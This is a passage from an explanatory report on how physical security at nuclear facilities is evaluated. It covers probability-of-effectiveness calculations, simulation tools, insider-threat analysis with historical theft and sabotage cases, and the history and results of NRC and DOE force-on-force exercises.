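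Leaving out the likelihood makes it harder to compare targets or decide how much to spend. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) uses a hypothetical power grid to show how much the choice can matter. The grid has a 10 percent chance of a blackout that loses 15 megawatt-hours, a 5 percent chance of one that loses 20, and a 0.1 percent chance of one that loses 1,000. Preventing the 15 megawatt-hour blackout reduces the expected loss the most, from 3.5 megawatt-hours to 2.0. Preventing the largest reduces it only to 2.5, but cuts the worst case from 1,000 to 20. An analyst who sets every likelihood to one would choose to prevent the largest blackout. That preference is easy to defend for a reactor core, but it could lead an owner to neglect smaller, much more common attacks.

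### The 2025 assessment of simulation tools

The assessment by Byrum and colleagues, who worked at Sandia and the NRC, covered the use of computer models throughout a vulnerability assessment, from describing the site to calculating P_E. It is not binding on licensees. Byrum's team compared types of tool, not competing products:

| Type of tool | Main use | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Path analysis | Finding weak paths and critical detection points | Low |
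| Tabletop visualization | Recording and replaying scenarios, planning exercises | Medium |
| Combat simulation | Modelling the fight between guards and attackers | High |

They recommended putting detection inside the combat simulation instead of calculating P_I separately. Each simulated sensor then randomly detects or misses the attackers, and the guards react only once they learn of the attack. P_E is the fraction of several hundred runs that the defenders win, so P_I and P_N are not multiplied. If detection comes late, the guards start late and may fight from worse positions, which a single fixed P_N would not reflect. Path analysis still helps to find routes worth simulating, especially at sites still being designed.

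The team also said that the calculated P_E should always be below 1, and acknowledged that this might unsettle security staff who are used to winning every exercise.

Verification checks that a program does what its developers intended, and validation checks how well it represents the real world for a particular use. Both contribute to accreditation, which applies to particular functions and can change between versions. For example, a combat simulation called Dante was only partly accredited for estimating P_N. Users should therefore ask which functions of their version are accredited and keep a copy of the test report.

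They recommended comparing simulations with live exercises, among other practices, but gave no figures on how closely the two agree. They also reported that some organisations alter a simulation's inputs until its results match their exercises, which they called inappropriate. Guards can win two exercises in a row by luck, so an analyst who makes the simulated guards shoot more accurately until they also win may only be fitting the model to that luck.

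### When failures are not independent

The usual calculation treats detection, delay and response as independent. Williams, Adams and colleagues (2021) objected in *Resilience-Based Performance Measures for Next-Generation Systems Security Engineering* that security depends on how these parts interact.

At the invented site, the fence sensor (P_D 0.5) and the door sensor (P_D 0.8) together give a P_I of 0.90. Suppose one operator handles both alarms and these figures apply only while he is paying attention. If he is inattentive 20 percent of the time and misses every alarm during that time, P_I falls from 0.90 to 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, and P_E falls from 0.72 to 0.58.

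Part of this drop would occur even if the operator's mistakes were independent. If he had a separate 20 percent chance of missing each alarm, P_I would be 0.78. The rest of the drop occurs because he misses both alarms when he is inattentive. With one operator who is inattentive 20 percent of the time, P_I could never exceed 0.8, however many sensors the owner added.

Dependence can also make P_E higher than the formula gives. Suppose half of all nights are clear, with a P_I of 0.99 and a P_N of 0.95, and half are foggy, with a P_I of 0.81 and a P_N of 0.65. The averages are 0.90 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.72, but the true P_E is 0.73 because the guards interrupt more attacks on clear nights, when they are also more likely to win. Shared failures are most harmful where the analysis relies on one layer to catch what another has missed.

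Analysts make a different error when they calculate P_I and P_N for different groups of guards. In the minimal model of a gunfight, four guards who arrived together won 74 percent of the time. If an analyst calculates P_I from the arrival of the first two and uses 0.74 for P_N, the result is too high, because guards who arrived in pairs won only 52 percent of the time. Multiplying P_I by P_N is correct as long as P_N describes the fights that follow an interruption.

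### Dynamic risk models

One reply to the objection is to model the connections. A team led by Williams and Adams represented the fictional Lone Pine plant as a network of data, power and human links. If a junction box loses power, every sensor that reports through it stops sending messages. The team cut links at random in 64 simulations and found that the number of messages reaching the alarm station did not fall linearly. The test had no intruders, so it measured how well the alarm system withstands damage and gave no value for P_E.

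Dynamic risk models such as EMRALD also include the fight and its timing. In one of the attacks that Christian and colleagues simulated at their hypothetical reactor site, the attackers try to drive off with a cask of spent fuel. Guards take 150 seconds on average to respond, but there is a 10 percent chance that their vehicle fails and the response takes twice as long. A gunfight lasts about five minutes, and each side has an even chance of winning. During the fight the attackers continue their task at half speed. The team ran the attack 100,000 times:

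| Outcome | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Attackers retreated early, after detection or a tool failure | 11,683 |
| Attackers continued and were never detected | 434 |
| Guards detected the attack but arrived too late | 4,491 |
| Guards arrived in time, but the attackers left with the cask during the fight | 38,329 |
| Guards arrived in time and lost the fight | 22,526 |
| Guards arrived in time and won the fight | 22,537 |

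Guards interrupted 94 percent of the attacks that went ahead but stopped only 26 percent, because many attackers drove away before the fight ended. Multiplying the interruption rate by the guards' 50 percent chance of winning a gunfight would have given 47 percent. With the early retreats included, P_E was 0.34.

EASI had given a P_I of 1 for this attack. With a ten-minute response, EASI gave 0.01 and EMRALD gave 0.45. EMRALD's figure was probably higher mainly because its attackers had an insider who failed half the time, and that failure made stealing the vehicle take four times as long. Adding realistic complications can therefore raise P_I as well as lower it. The team chose the probabilities and delays arbitrarily, so the results show that such interactions can matter, but not how much at a real site.

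To check their model, Christian's team removed the extra complications and compared it with EASI. EMRALD gave a P_I of 0.90 and EASI gave 0.89. This shows that the two programs give similar results under the same assumptions, but not that either can predict the outcome of an exercise. Sandia's *A Complex Systems Approach to More Resilient Multi-Layered Security Systems*, prompted by the 2012 intrusion at the Y-12 weapons plant, likewise relied on a comparison with another program, the combat simulation Umbra. Do, Meece and colleagues (2026), in *iFAN Ecosystem*, also criticised static models, but their own three-dimensional simulation of intruders, robots and drones was still in development.

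### Ranking upgrades and predicting attacks

P_E is most useful for comparing upgrades, because many errors affect each option similarly. Suppose the owner of the invented site can improve either the hatch sensor or the guards' training, and P_N is the same on both routes. Even perfect guards would raise P_E on the hatch path only to 0.65, while the sensor would raise it to 0.9 × P_N. The sensor is the better choice whenever P_N is above about 0.72, so the owner does not need to know whether P_N is 0.75 or 0.95.

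The ranking can still be wrong if the model omits the problem that an upgrade would fix. If the operator misses everything 20 percent of the time, and a second operator is equally unreliable but independent of the first, the chance that both miss everything is 4 percent. Adding the second operator would therefore raise P_I from 0.72 to 0.86. An analyst who assumed that the first operator was always alert would see no benefit in hiring the second.

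Analysts can also show how uncertain a result is. In an example with invented data, Byrum and colleagues reported an even chance that the true P_E was at least 0.89 and a 95 percent chance that it was at least 0.75. An owner who needs a P_E of 0.8 would learn more from these two figures than from a single estimate of 0.89.

A P_E of 0.72 applies to an attacker who matches the design basis threat and uses the scenario the analyst chose, so it does not mean that 28 percent of real attacks would succeed. Real attackers may be weaker, choose a worse route or give up at the fence, in which case the defences would stop more than 72 percent of them. They may also be stronger than the design basis threat, or know about a weakness the analyst missed.

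## How are defences against insiders evaluated?

The calculations so far mostly cover attackers who start outside the fence. An insider may already be working in the building and may control the sensors that would detect an accomplice.

On the invented path from fence to vault, P_I was 0.90 with a 400-second response. If an employee silences the alarms on the fence and the outer door, the vault sensor is the first that can detect the saboteur. Only 360 seconds then remain, so P_I falls to zero. With the uncertain times used earlier, EASI would give a P_I of about 0.29 instead of 0.81.

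An employee who acts alone fits the timeline even less well. His badge gets him through the gate and the door, and if his job takes him into the vault, he can open that too. None of this sets off an alarm, and the barriers delay him by seconds. He can also tamper with one piece of equipment and wait a week to see whether anyone notices before tampering with the next. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) therefore warns evaluators that a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant" to an insider.

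### Access, authority and knowledge

An insider has at least one of three advantages over an outsider: access to rooms, equipment, computer networks or sensitive information; authority to carry out operations or give orders; and knowledge, such as how the alarms, records and guards work. One of these can be enough. In an example from the IAEA, a manager at headquarters with little access to the site issues a false order to deliver material somewhere else. Contractors, emergency crews and visiting inspectors can also be insiders.

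The guide also sorts insiders by what they are willing to do:

| Category | What the insider does | What the defenders must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an attacker without knowing it, for example by opening a malicious email | Prevent the mistake or limit its effects |
| Passive | Gives an attacker information and does nothing else | Notice the leak, preferably before the attack |
| Active, non-violent | Steals, tampers or opens doors by stealth or deceit | Detect and identify the insider |
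| Active, violent | Does the same but is willing to use force | Detect the insider, arrive in time and win |

Any insider may work with an outsider, and active insiders may also work alone or with other insiders. Whether an insider is violent matters because a non-violent one will probably give up once someone confronts him. The IAEA counts a non-violent insider as neutralized as soon as the site has identified him, so the evaluation depends mostly on detection. However, he may turn violent under pressure, and an evaluator who assumes he won't could be badly wrong.

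### Finding the employee with the best chance

Evaluators sort staff into groups by access, authority and knowledge, and pair each group with each target. For each pair, they list the acts the insider would have to carry out and the measures that might detect each one.

*Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology* works through one such case at an invented site. A process operator enters a storeroom while his colleagues are on a break and hides some highly enriched uranium under his coat. He carries it out of the building along with a sample for the laboratory, hides it on the way, and takes it off the site at the end of the day. The radiation monitor at the building's exit is very likely to react. But the slides give a very low chance that anyone will recognise the theft, presumably because the guard expects a sample to set off the monitor. No step scores better than low,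 so the overall rating is low.

The proposed upgrades require two people to enter the storeroom and work there together, so the operator now has a witness. A separate team also carries the samples, so he has no excuse for setting off the monitor. With these changes, the rating rises to very high.

That rating depends on how well the witness watches. Under the IAEA guide, both people need a clear view of each other and of the material, and enough training to recognise a wrong action. Managers should also change the pairs, because friends become complacent. Even an alert partner may not prevent a theft if both people are coerced. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers to force them to open it, and stole £26 million.

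A numerical version of the evaluation can compare groups of staff. In another hypothetical storeroom, people work in pairs, and guards at the building exit operate a radiation monitor and search bags. If these measures' chances of detection are independent, they combine in the same way as those of sensors on a path.

| Who steals | Colleagues report odd behaviour | Entering the store | Taking the material | Leaving the building | Overall chance of detection |
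|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| A maintenance worker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| An exit guard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Two operators who form a pair | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| An operator and an exit guard | 0.19 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.68 |

Among insiders acting alone, the exit guard is the most likely to escape detection because he controls the strongest check, even though his job gives him no reason to enter the storeroom. If the site posts a second guard at the exit who would catch a dishonest colleague half the time, the chance of detecting the first guard alone rises to 0.91, and the chance of detecting him and the operator working together rises to 0.84.

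A dishonest guard is a realistic possibility. Bunn and Sagan cited a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in the same database. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Evaluators cannot easily check every possible conspiracy. A site with 20 groups of staff has 190 pairs of groups and 1,140 trios. The IAEA suggests instead evaluating the measures that make collusion harder, such as dividing access and duties so that a conspiracy needs more people.

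The table leaves out material accounting, in which staff compare the recorded amount of material with the amount they can find and measure. If a monthly inventory would reveal a missing container 95 percent of the time, including it would raise the chance of detecting the lone operator from 0.93 to more than 0.99. But if the operator took the container home the same day, the inventory would probably come too late to stop him. An evaluator should include the inventory only if the operator would have to keep the material on site until it took place.

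### Slow theft

A thief can take amounts too small for the monitor or the accounts to reveal, and repeat the theft until he has enough. If he needs 40 removals and each has a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance of detecting him at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87. If each removal has a 1 percent chance of detection, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33.

Taking less each time helps the thief only if the chance of detection per removal falls by a larger factor than the number of removals rises. If he halves the amount, he needs 80 removals. If the chance of detection per removal also halves, to 2.5 percent, the overall chance of detection stays at 0.87. If it drops from 5 percent to 1 percent because the amount is now near the monitor's detection limit, the overall chance falls to 0.55.

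The calculation assumes that each removal gives the site a new, independent chance of detection. This is reasonable for random bag searches, but wrong if the 5 percent represents the analyst's doubt about whether the monitor can sense such a small amount at all. In that case the monitor will detect either the first removal or none of them, and the total probability of detection remains 5 percent after 40 removals.

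Detection may also come too late. If each removal has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the thief has about an even chance of completing 13 removals undetected, so the site could easily lose a third of the material before it catches him. The IAEA advises sites to detect a slow theft before the insider has accumulated the quantity he wants, whether he hides it on site or takes it home each time.

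Inventories can help detect slow theft because small losses add up. Measurements are inexact, and some material stays in pipes or goes into waste, so the site has to tolerate small differences between its records and the measured stock. Suppose that without theft, a plant's monthly difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 100 grams, and staff investigate only shortages above 300 grams. A thief who takes 100 grams a month has a 2.3 percent chance of triggering an investigation in any one month, and a 24 percent chance over a year.

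If the errors are independent from month to month, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 346 grams. Staff who also investigate any yearly shortage above three times that figure, or 1,039 grams, have a 68 percent chance of detecting the missing 1,200 grams. But by then the thief has had a year to move the material. Anyone who can falsify the records may also defeat both checks.

### The Luch theft and other cases

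Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, worked with uranium enriched to 90 percent and stole some of it. He described the theft in a 1996 television interview, Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gives the wrong first name. Between May and September 1992, he filled small vials while his colleagues were out smoking and took them home one or two at a time. He collected 1,538 grams, which he hoped to sell for about 500 dollars to replace his refrigerator and stove.

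The plant accepted losses of around 3 percent as unavoidable, a limit that *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called unusually high. Smirnov weighed and recorded the material himself, and he found that by working neatly he could keep about 1 percent a month without anyone noticing. The plant had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched bags. He took about 26 vials, each holding about 60 grams. If he had carried them out one at a time, and a search had a 5 percent chance of finding each vial, the chance of catching him would have been 74 percent.

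Police arrested Smirnov at a railway station because he was standing with neighbours suspected of stealing batteries. His account may flatter him in places, but Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, also reported that police caught him during an unrelated investigation.

Potter and Sokova listed ten cases of theft from the former Soviet Union between 1992 and 1995 that involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In most of them, an employee acted alone out of economic hardship and had little idea how to find a buyer. Most of the buyers were undercover police or intelligence agents. A thief with a real buyer would be less likely to appear on such a list, and Potter and Sokova thought the true number of cases was probably much larger. Russian officials later reported a more organised attempt in 1998, when a group of employees at a facility in the Chelyabinsk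 region tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The security service stopped them before they removed any.

Insiders have also committed sabotage. In 1982, an insider detonated explosives on the reactor vessel at South Africa's Koeberg plant before the plant began operating. In 2012, staff at San Onofre in California found engine coolant in the oil system of an emergency diesel generator, and the company reported evidence of possible tampering. According to Bunn and Sagan, the generator would have failed if the plant had needed it.

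The reactor at San Onofre was shut down at the time, and the motive may only have been to send management a message. The case still shows how an insider could defeat a plan that relies on guarded equipment. At the invented plant with two pumps and a diesel generator, an insider could disable the generator without being noticed and leave. The plant would lose its cooling the next time the grid failed, even if guards and sensors kept every outsider away.

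### Vetting and reliability programmes

Employers try to keep such people out by checking identity, work history, criminal record and finances before giving anyone access. Bunn and Sagan argued that managers trust these checks too much. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Other employees become criminals only after years in the job. Smirnov, for example, had worked at Luch for more than 25 years, according to the US broadcaster PBS. A background check also cannot prevent an honest employee from giving in to kidnappers.

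Colleagues may also ignore warning signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access to non-vital areas. In 2010 police in Yemen arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. At work he had called non-Muslims "infidels" and warned fellow union members about a holy war, but apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to.

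These examples come from a guide to failures, and many are from outside the nuclear industry. They show that vetting can fail, but not how often it fails or how many dishonest applicants it turns away.

The same guide also cites evidence for reliability programmes, which keep assessing people after they start work. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had worried colleagues or supervisors beforehand, and 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan concluded that employers should deal with complaints and bullying managers, which costs little and may prevent some attacks. The IAEA recommends repeated trustworthiness checks and suggests random drug and alcohol tests and help for employees with money or health problems. A site can also temporarily reduce someone's access without dismissing them.

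The 97 percent figure is easy to misread because it covers only people who went on to commit sabotage. Suppose one of a site's 1,000 employees is planning a theft, and that colleagues would report 97 percent of thieves for worrying behaviour, but also 5 percent of honest staff. They would report about 51 people, about 50 of them innocent. The reports would be useful if managers responded with a conversation or a closer look at the records, but not if they treated each one as proof. At Luch, a check for money worries might have picked out much of the workforce, since inflation was eroding everyone's pay.

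Evidence that such programmes prevent nuclear theft or sabotage is thin. The IAEA acknowledges that preventive measures are hard to evaluate quantitatively, and Bunn and Sagan did not know how much disgruntlement contributes to serious nuclear crimes. US rules nevertheless require power plants to run fitness-for-duty programmes, partly to provide reasonable assurance that staff are trustworthy and reliable. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed fewer random drug and alcohol tests for most employees who do not perform critical safety or security tasks, along with changes to access authorization.

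### Can live exercises test for insiders?

Organisers of a force-on-force exercise can give the mock attackers information that a passive insider might supply, or leave a door unlocked for them. This tests whether the guards can cope with attackers who have an insider's help, but not whether anyone would have noticed the insider beforehand. An exercise that lasts a few hours also cannot reproduce a theft that takes months.

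Bunn and Sagan considered realistic tests of insider protection very difficult. Staff tend to be more alert when they know about a test, but a secret test could interfere with safety or put the tester at risk, since an armed guard may mistake them for a real thief.

Single measures are easier to test. One manufacturer was very confident that its radiation monitor would detect a test sample, but a security expert from Lawrence Livermore carried the sample through undetected in three of five attempts. With so few attempts, the 95 percent interval for the chance of detection is wide, from about 0.12 to 0.77, but the result still casts doubt on the manufacturer's confidence. Researchers who studied 120 types of tamper-indicating seal could defeat every one without the usual inspection revealing it.

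The IAEA also recommends testing whether employees follow procedures. A manager could, for example, ask one member of a storeroom pair to break a minor rule and see whether the other reports it. After enough trials, the analyst would have some evidence for the 0.6 in the table, which would otherwise be a guess.

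## How is a force-on-force exercise run, and with what results?

Live exercises are best suited to attacks by armed outsiders, which last minutes and end with one side winning. In 2025 the NRC spent two separate weeks at each site to stage two mock attacks of this kind. In April 2026 it decided to give site owners a larger part in the planning, but the 2025 results come from the earlier procedure.

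### Planning week and exercise week

During planning week, NRC inspectors toured the site, studied its written defence strategy, and learned how many guards would respond and from which positions. They tested the strategy against a series of attacks in tabletop drills on a model of the site, and discussed what the police would do. They used these findings and earlier inspection reports to write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command helped write the scenarios. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, these advisers also coach the mock attackers and independently evaluate their performance.

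The mock attackers came from one of two standing teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, managed one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra managed the other. At the end of planning week, the inspectors gave the team their scenarios, and the team wrote a detailed mission plan for each. After approving the plans, the inspectors passed them to the plant's owner, who had to organise the exercise around them.

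The owner had two weeks to do this. Staff drew up a schedule of events and a list of tasks for the controllers, who monitor and referee the exercise, and worked out how to simulate anything that could not be done for real. The attackers used the time to rehearse. The owner could also challenge a scenario as unrealistic, too vague, or beyond the design basis threat. For instance, an owner might object to a tool that the threat description does not include, because a win that depended on that tool would not show that the site had failed to meet its obligations. In response to outside feedback, NRC staff plan to extend the two-week period to three weeks starting in 2027.

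During exercise week, the site needed two guard forces, one to fight the mock attackers and one to keep protecting the plant. The participants fired blanks from weapons fitted with lasers, and sensors on their bodies registered the hits. DOE supplied this equipment so that every site used the same standard. The attackers tried to reach and "destroy" every item in a target set. Afterwards the owner held a critique. The inspectors assessed both the fight and the critique, and checked that the owner had recorded any faults for correction. If a fault was serious, the owner put a temporary measure in place until a permanent one was ready.

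Owners also ran their own exercise every year. The NRC began inspecting these owner-run exercises more closely in 2014, when it cut the number of exercises it led at each inspection from three to two.

### What counts as a win

The NRC's 2025 report sorts exercises into four outcomes. The examples use the invented plant from earlier, with a target set of two pumps.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
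|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carry out the approved strategy successfully | Guards stop the attackers before they reach either pump |
| Marginal | The guards save the target set as a whole, but the attackers destroy part of it first | Attackers destroy pump A, and guards stop them on the way to pump B |
| Ineffective | The site fails to show that its strategy works | Attackers destroy both pumps |
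| Indeterminate | Something abnormal makes the result unreliable | A controller accidentally gives away the attackers' position |

The NRC may rule an exercise indeterminate when the guards win with a tactic that is not part of the site's strategy or that conflicts with their training. This is reasonable because the guards on the next shift might not use the same tactic.

A marginal result is possible only when the target set has at least two items. If the diesel generator is the only target, the attackers either destroy it or they do not. A 2026 background paper by NRC staff leaves out the marginal category and calls an exercise ineffective only when the attackers destroy every item in the target set. Under that wording, an exercise in which they destroy only pump A would apparently count as effective.

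### The results for 2025

The NRC carried out 18 inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel plant. Each was meant to include two exercises, but bad weather stopped two of the 36 and a lapse in government funding stopped one. The NRC rated 30 of the remaining 33 effective, one marginal, two ineffective and none indeterminate.

The guards therefore lost 6 percent of the exercises outright. Because there were so few exercises, the 95 percent interval for the underlying chance of a loss, averaged over sites, is wide, at about 1 to 21 percent by the adjusted Wald method.

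The number of ineffective exercises has been low for years:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Losses averaged one a year. If the true rate stayed at one a year, chance alone would produce no losses in about 37 percent of years, one in another 37 percent, and two or more in the remaining 26 percent. The rise from none in 2024 to two in 2025 is therefore not evidence that security got worse.

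The NRC gave all eight losses a Green rating, the lowest of its four levels of significance. Green means that the NRC takes no further action once the owner has corrected the fault. The NRC rates the deficiency that led to the loss, so an exercise can be rated Green even if the attackers simulated damage to a reactor core.

### The exercises of 1991 to 2001

The NRC's earlier programme, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE), had much worse results. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reported that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that guards at 27 of the 57 (47 percent) had failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed the NRC for stricter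 security.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998), the programme had three staff and a budget of $90,000 a year, while preparing for one evaluation could cost an owner between $140,000 and $800,000. Some owners complained about the cost and doubted the NRC's authority to run the tests. In September 1998 the NRC stopped the exercises, citing a shrinking budget and a reorganisation. Eleven of its inspection officials objected in writing. NRC (1998) replied that it had not lowered its security requirements and that the programme had already led to weaknesses being corrected. The exercises later resumed and continued until the attacks of September 11, 2001.

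Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, objected to treating the results as a failure rate and told Congress that the exercises were "not pass-fail exams" (Meserve, 2002, *Nuclear Power Plant Security*). He said their main purpose was to find and correct weaknesses, and that a weakness did not necessarily mean a credible attack could cause a release of radiation. He also pointed out that the attackers knew the plant's layout, target sets and defensive strategy in advance.

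The fullest account of the results is in GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), for which the audit agency of Congress read the reports of all 80 evaluations. Many owners had strengthened their defences for the occasion:

| Defences during the evaluation | Evaluations | Guards lost at least one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beforehand | 45 | 10 (22 percent) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54 percent) |
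| All | 80 | 29 (36 percent) |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 27 losses among the first 57 plants. If both counts used the same criterion, guards lost in only two of the 23 later evaluations. Either the plants improved very quickly or the criteria differed. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the programme's leader, David Orrik, as saying that 47 percent of plants had "significant weaknesses", which could include problems other than a lost exercise.

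### Why 47 percent and 6 percent are not comparable

The 47 percent is a share of plants and the 6 percent is a share of exercises, and a plant that faces several attacks has several chances to lose. The security manager at the San Onofre plant in California told the Los Angeles Times that OSRE might run five or six scenarios against his guards. If each plant faced five attacks and had an independent 12 percent chance of losing each one, 47 percent of plants would lose at least once (1 − 0.88⁵). The true loss rate per exercise was probably higher than 12 percent, because a weak plant was likely to lose more than once.

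The two ineffective exercises in 2025 took place at one or two of the 18 sites, or 6 to 11 percent of sites. This is still well below 47 percent, but each site faced only two attacks.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*, the NRC tested 23 plants that year and had no findings at 12. The other 11, or 48 percent, had at least one finding, which is almost the same as the old failure rate. But a finding can be a minor fault that has little effect on who wins. The group's *Nuclear inSecurity* describes other results, from more than a decade after 2001, in which guards lost only one of 65 exercises.

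The exercises themselves also changed:

| | 1991–2001 | 2025 | Whom the old arrangement favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Off-duty guards and managers, with no training in attack | Standing teams that rehearse | Defenders |
| Assumed threat | Part of the design basis threat | The tougher threat adopted after 2001 | Defenders |
| Weapons | Mostly rubber guns, with controllers judging the hits | Lasers and blanks | Unclear |
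| Attacks per evaluation | Several | Two | Attackers |

Extra guards also helped the defenders in the earlier programme. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the security plan called for, 80 percent more on average. The NRC stopped allowing this in November 2000, but only eight more evaluations took place before the programme ended. The official in charge admitted that the NRC had left out some of the attackers' capabilities. He thought the guards would have lost so often with these included that the programme might have been cancelled.

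Guards in the 1990s had several advantages over guards in 2025 but still seem to have lost more often. This suggests that security improved, but the published figures do not show by how much.

### How much of the improvement came from testing?

After 2001, the NRC assumed a larger and better-equipped attacking force, set stricter training requirements for guards, and limited their working hours. Over the same period, owners hired more guards and built more barriers. The Nuclear Energy Institute put the cost of these improvements at more than $1.2 billion by 2006, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

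The NRC tried out new exercises in 2003 and 2004 and began its redesigned inspections in November 2004. By November 2005 it had inspected 20 of the 65 sites and reported that they had generally performed well. GAO staff watched three inspections and considered one site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". Since most sites did well on their first new inspection, feedback from these inspections cannot explain much of their success. The new requirements and the spending probably explain more, although owners had also learned from OSRE and some had taken part in the trial exercises.

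The 80 OSRE reports offer some evidence that preparing for a test helps guards win exercises. Sites that prepared lost at least one exercise in 22 percent of evaluations, compared with 54 percent for sites that did not. If preparation had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. But owners chose whether to prepare, and well-run plants may be more likely both to prepare and to win. Owners could also send the extra guards home afterwards, because the NRC could enforce only what was in the security plan, so the results are little evidence of how secure the sites were at other times.

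People who took part also thought that the tests helped. Orrik said security managers had told him that they could not justify paying for continued training and threat analysis without the prospect of another evaluation. He was defending his own programme, so the testimony of San Onofre's manager, Jack Wallace, may be stronger evidence. Wallace's company had to pay to prepare for the test, yet he said that it had followed the NRC team's recommendations and that they had improved its security. Wallace's own drills used only one or two scenarios and lacked an outside perspective.

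Exercises are most clearly useful for correcting particular faults. NRC staff gave the example of guards who risked shooting each other during exercises. Feedback led sites to improve how guards move and identify targets. The staff reported that exercises uncover fewer weaknesses than they used to, but still reveal some that inspectors cannot see in documents.

Such corrections were sometimes slow. During OSRE, the NRC took an average of 98 days to send an owner its report and then allowed an average of 51 more days for a permanent correction. In the meantime, owners had to provide temporary protection against severe problems.

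### How the Department of Energy tests its sites

DOE was already running more demanding exercises than the NRC when GAO compared the two agencies in 2003. DOE's rules called for a yearly exercise at every facility, while the NRC had tested each plant about once every eight years. DOE drew its mock attackers from guard forces across its sites and trained them in offensive tactics. It usually used laser equipment, and it tested against the full design basis threat and sometimes beyond it.

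DOE gave sites up to a year's notice and let them strengthen their defences, but any improvement made for the exercise had to become part of the security plan. Inspectors returned later to check that it was still in place.

DOE's assessors now choose each scenario from a catalogue for the site. The site's vulnerability assessment team writes the scenarios, a federal security official at the site approves them, and they stay in the catalogue until they no longer apply. NRC staff studied this arrangement in a working group that began in 2024 and drew on it when they proposed giving plant owners a larger role in writing scenarios.

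A catalogue of this kind can link the exercise to the calculations. Suppose the assessment team estimated a P_E of 0.95 for an attack through a loading bay, and the guards lose when the assessors stage that attack. The loss could be bad luck, since the guards would lose one time in 20 even if the estimate were right, but it gives the team a good reason to check its assumptions about the attack. The exercise cannot provide the same check on attacks the team never thought of, because they will not be in the catalogue.

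DOE assessors also test single parts of the protection system, which is cheaper than running a force-on-force exercise and can give better evidence about each part. If a fence sensor misses one intruder in ten, an exercise in which the attackers cross the fence once has a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault. Testers who cross it 30 times have a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

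The U.S. Department of Energy's 2016 guide contains procedures for testing sensors, cameras, access controls, radios, duress alarms and backup power. To test an indoor sensor, assessors may walk through the area it covers and check whether it still works when the temperature, humidity or supply voltage changes. They choose what to test from documents, interviews and maintenance records, and concentrate on equipment that seems likely to have problems. If several doors have identical alarms, they may test only some of them. They confirm each result with the site's representatives on the spot, because the same people are hard to bring together again.

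Other tests check whether guards and operators know and follow the procedures. Some of these must be kept secret from the people being tested, but the assessors still coordinate them with someone at the site and take particular care over safety.

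## How far can an announced exercise be trusted?

A live mock attack cannot be a surprise, because armed guards might mistake the attackers for real ones and shoot them. The site therefore knows the date in advance, and some of its staff know the plan. Critics have long questioned how much a successful defense under those conditions proves.

### Notice and preparation

Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that the NRC announced its exercises 8 to 12 weeks ahead. She also cited a GAO finding that guards could tell to within minutes when an attack would begin.

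With that much warning, a site can repair its sensors, cancel leave and rehearse. GAO found that sites that strengthened their defences before an OSRE evaluation, the NRC's test before 2001, lost less often than sites that did not. By Lyman's account, however, nearly half the plants tested by 1998 failed even though their owners had improved security beforehand. An announced exercise therefore measures how well guards fight when they are ready. If they win 95 percent of the fights they expect and 70 percent of those they don't, even a hundred announced exercises would reveal only the first figure. A loss is stronger evidence than a win, because guards who lose after weeks of warning would probably do no better without it.

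Sites need some notice of an exercise, if only to bring in a second guard force and prepare the controllers, but they can limit the advantage it gives the guards being tested. Wackenhut, the company that guarded DOE's Y-12 weapons plant, adopted a "snapshot" rule under which it recorded where guards were at a given moment and started the exercise with guards in those places. This stops managers from moving extra people into position, though the guards may still be more alert than usual.

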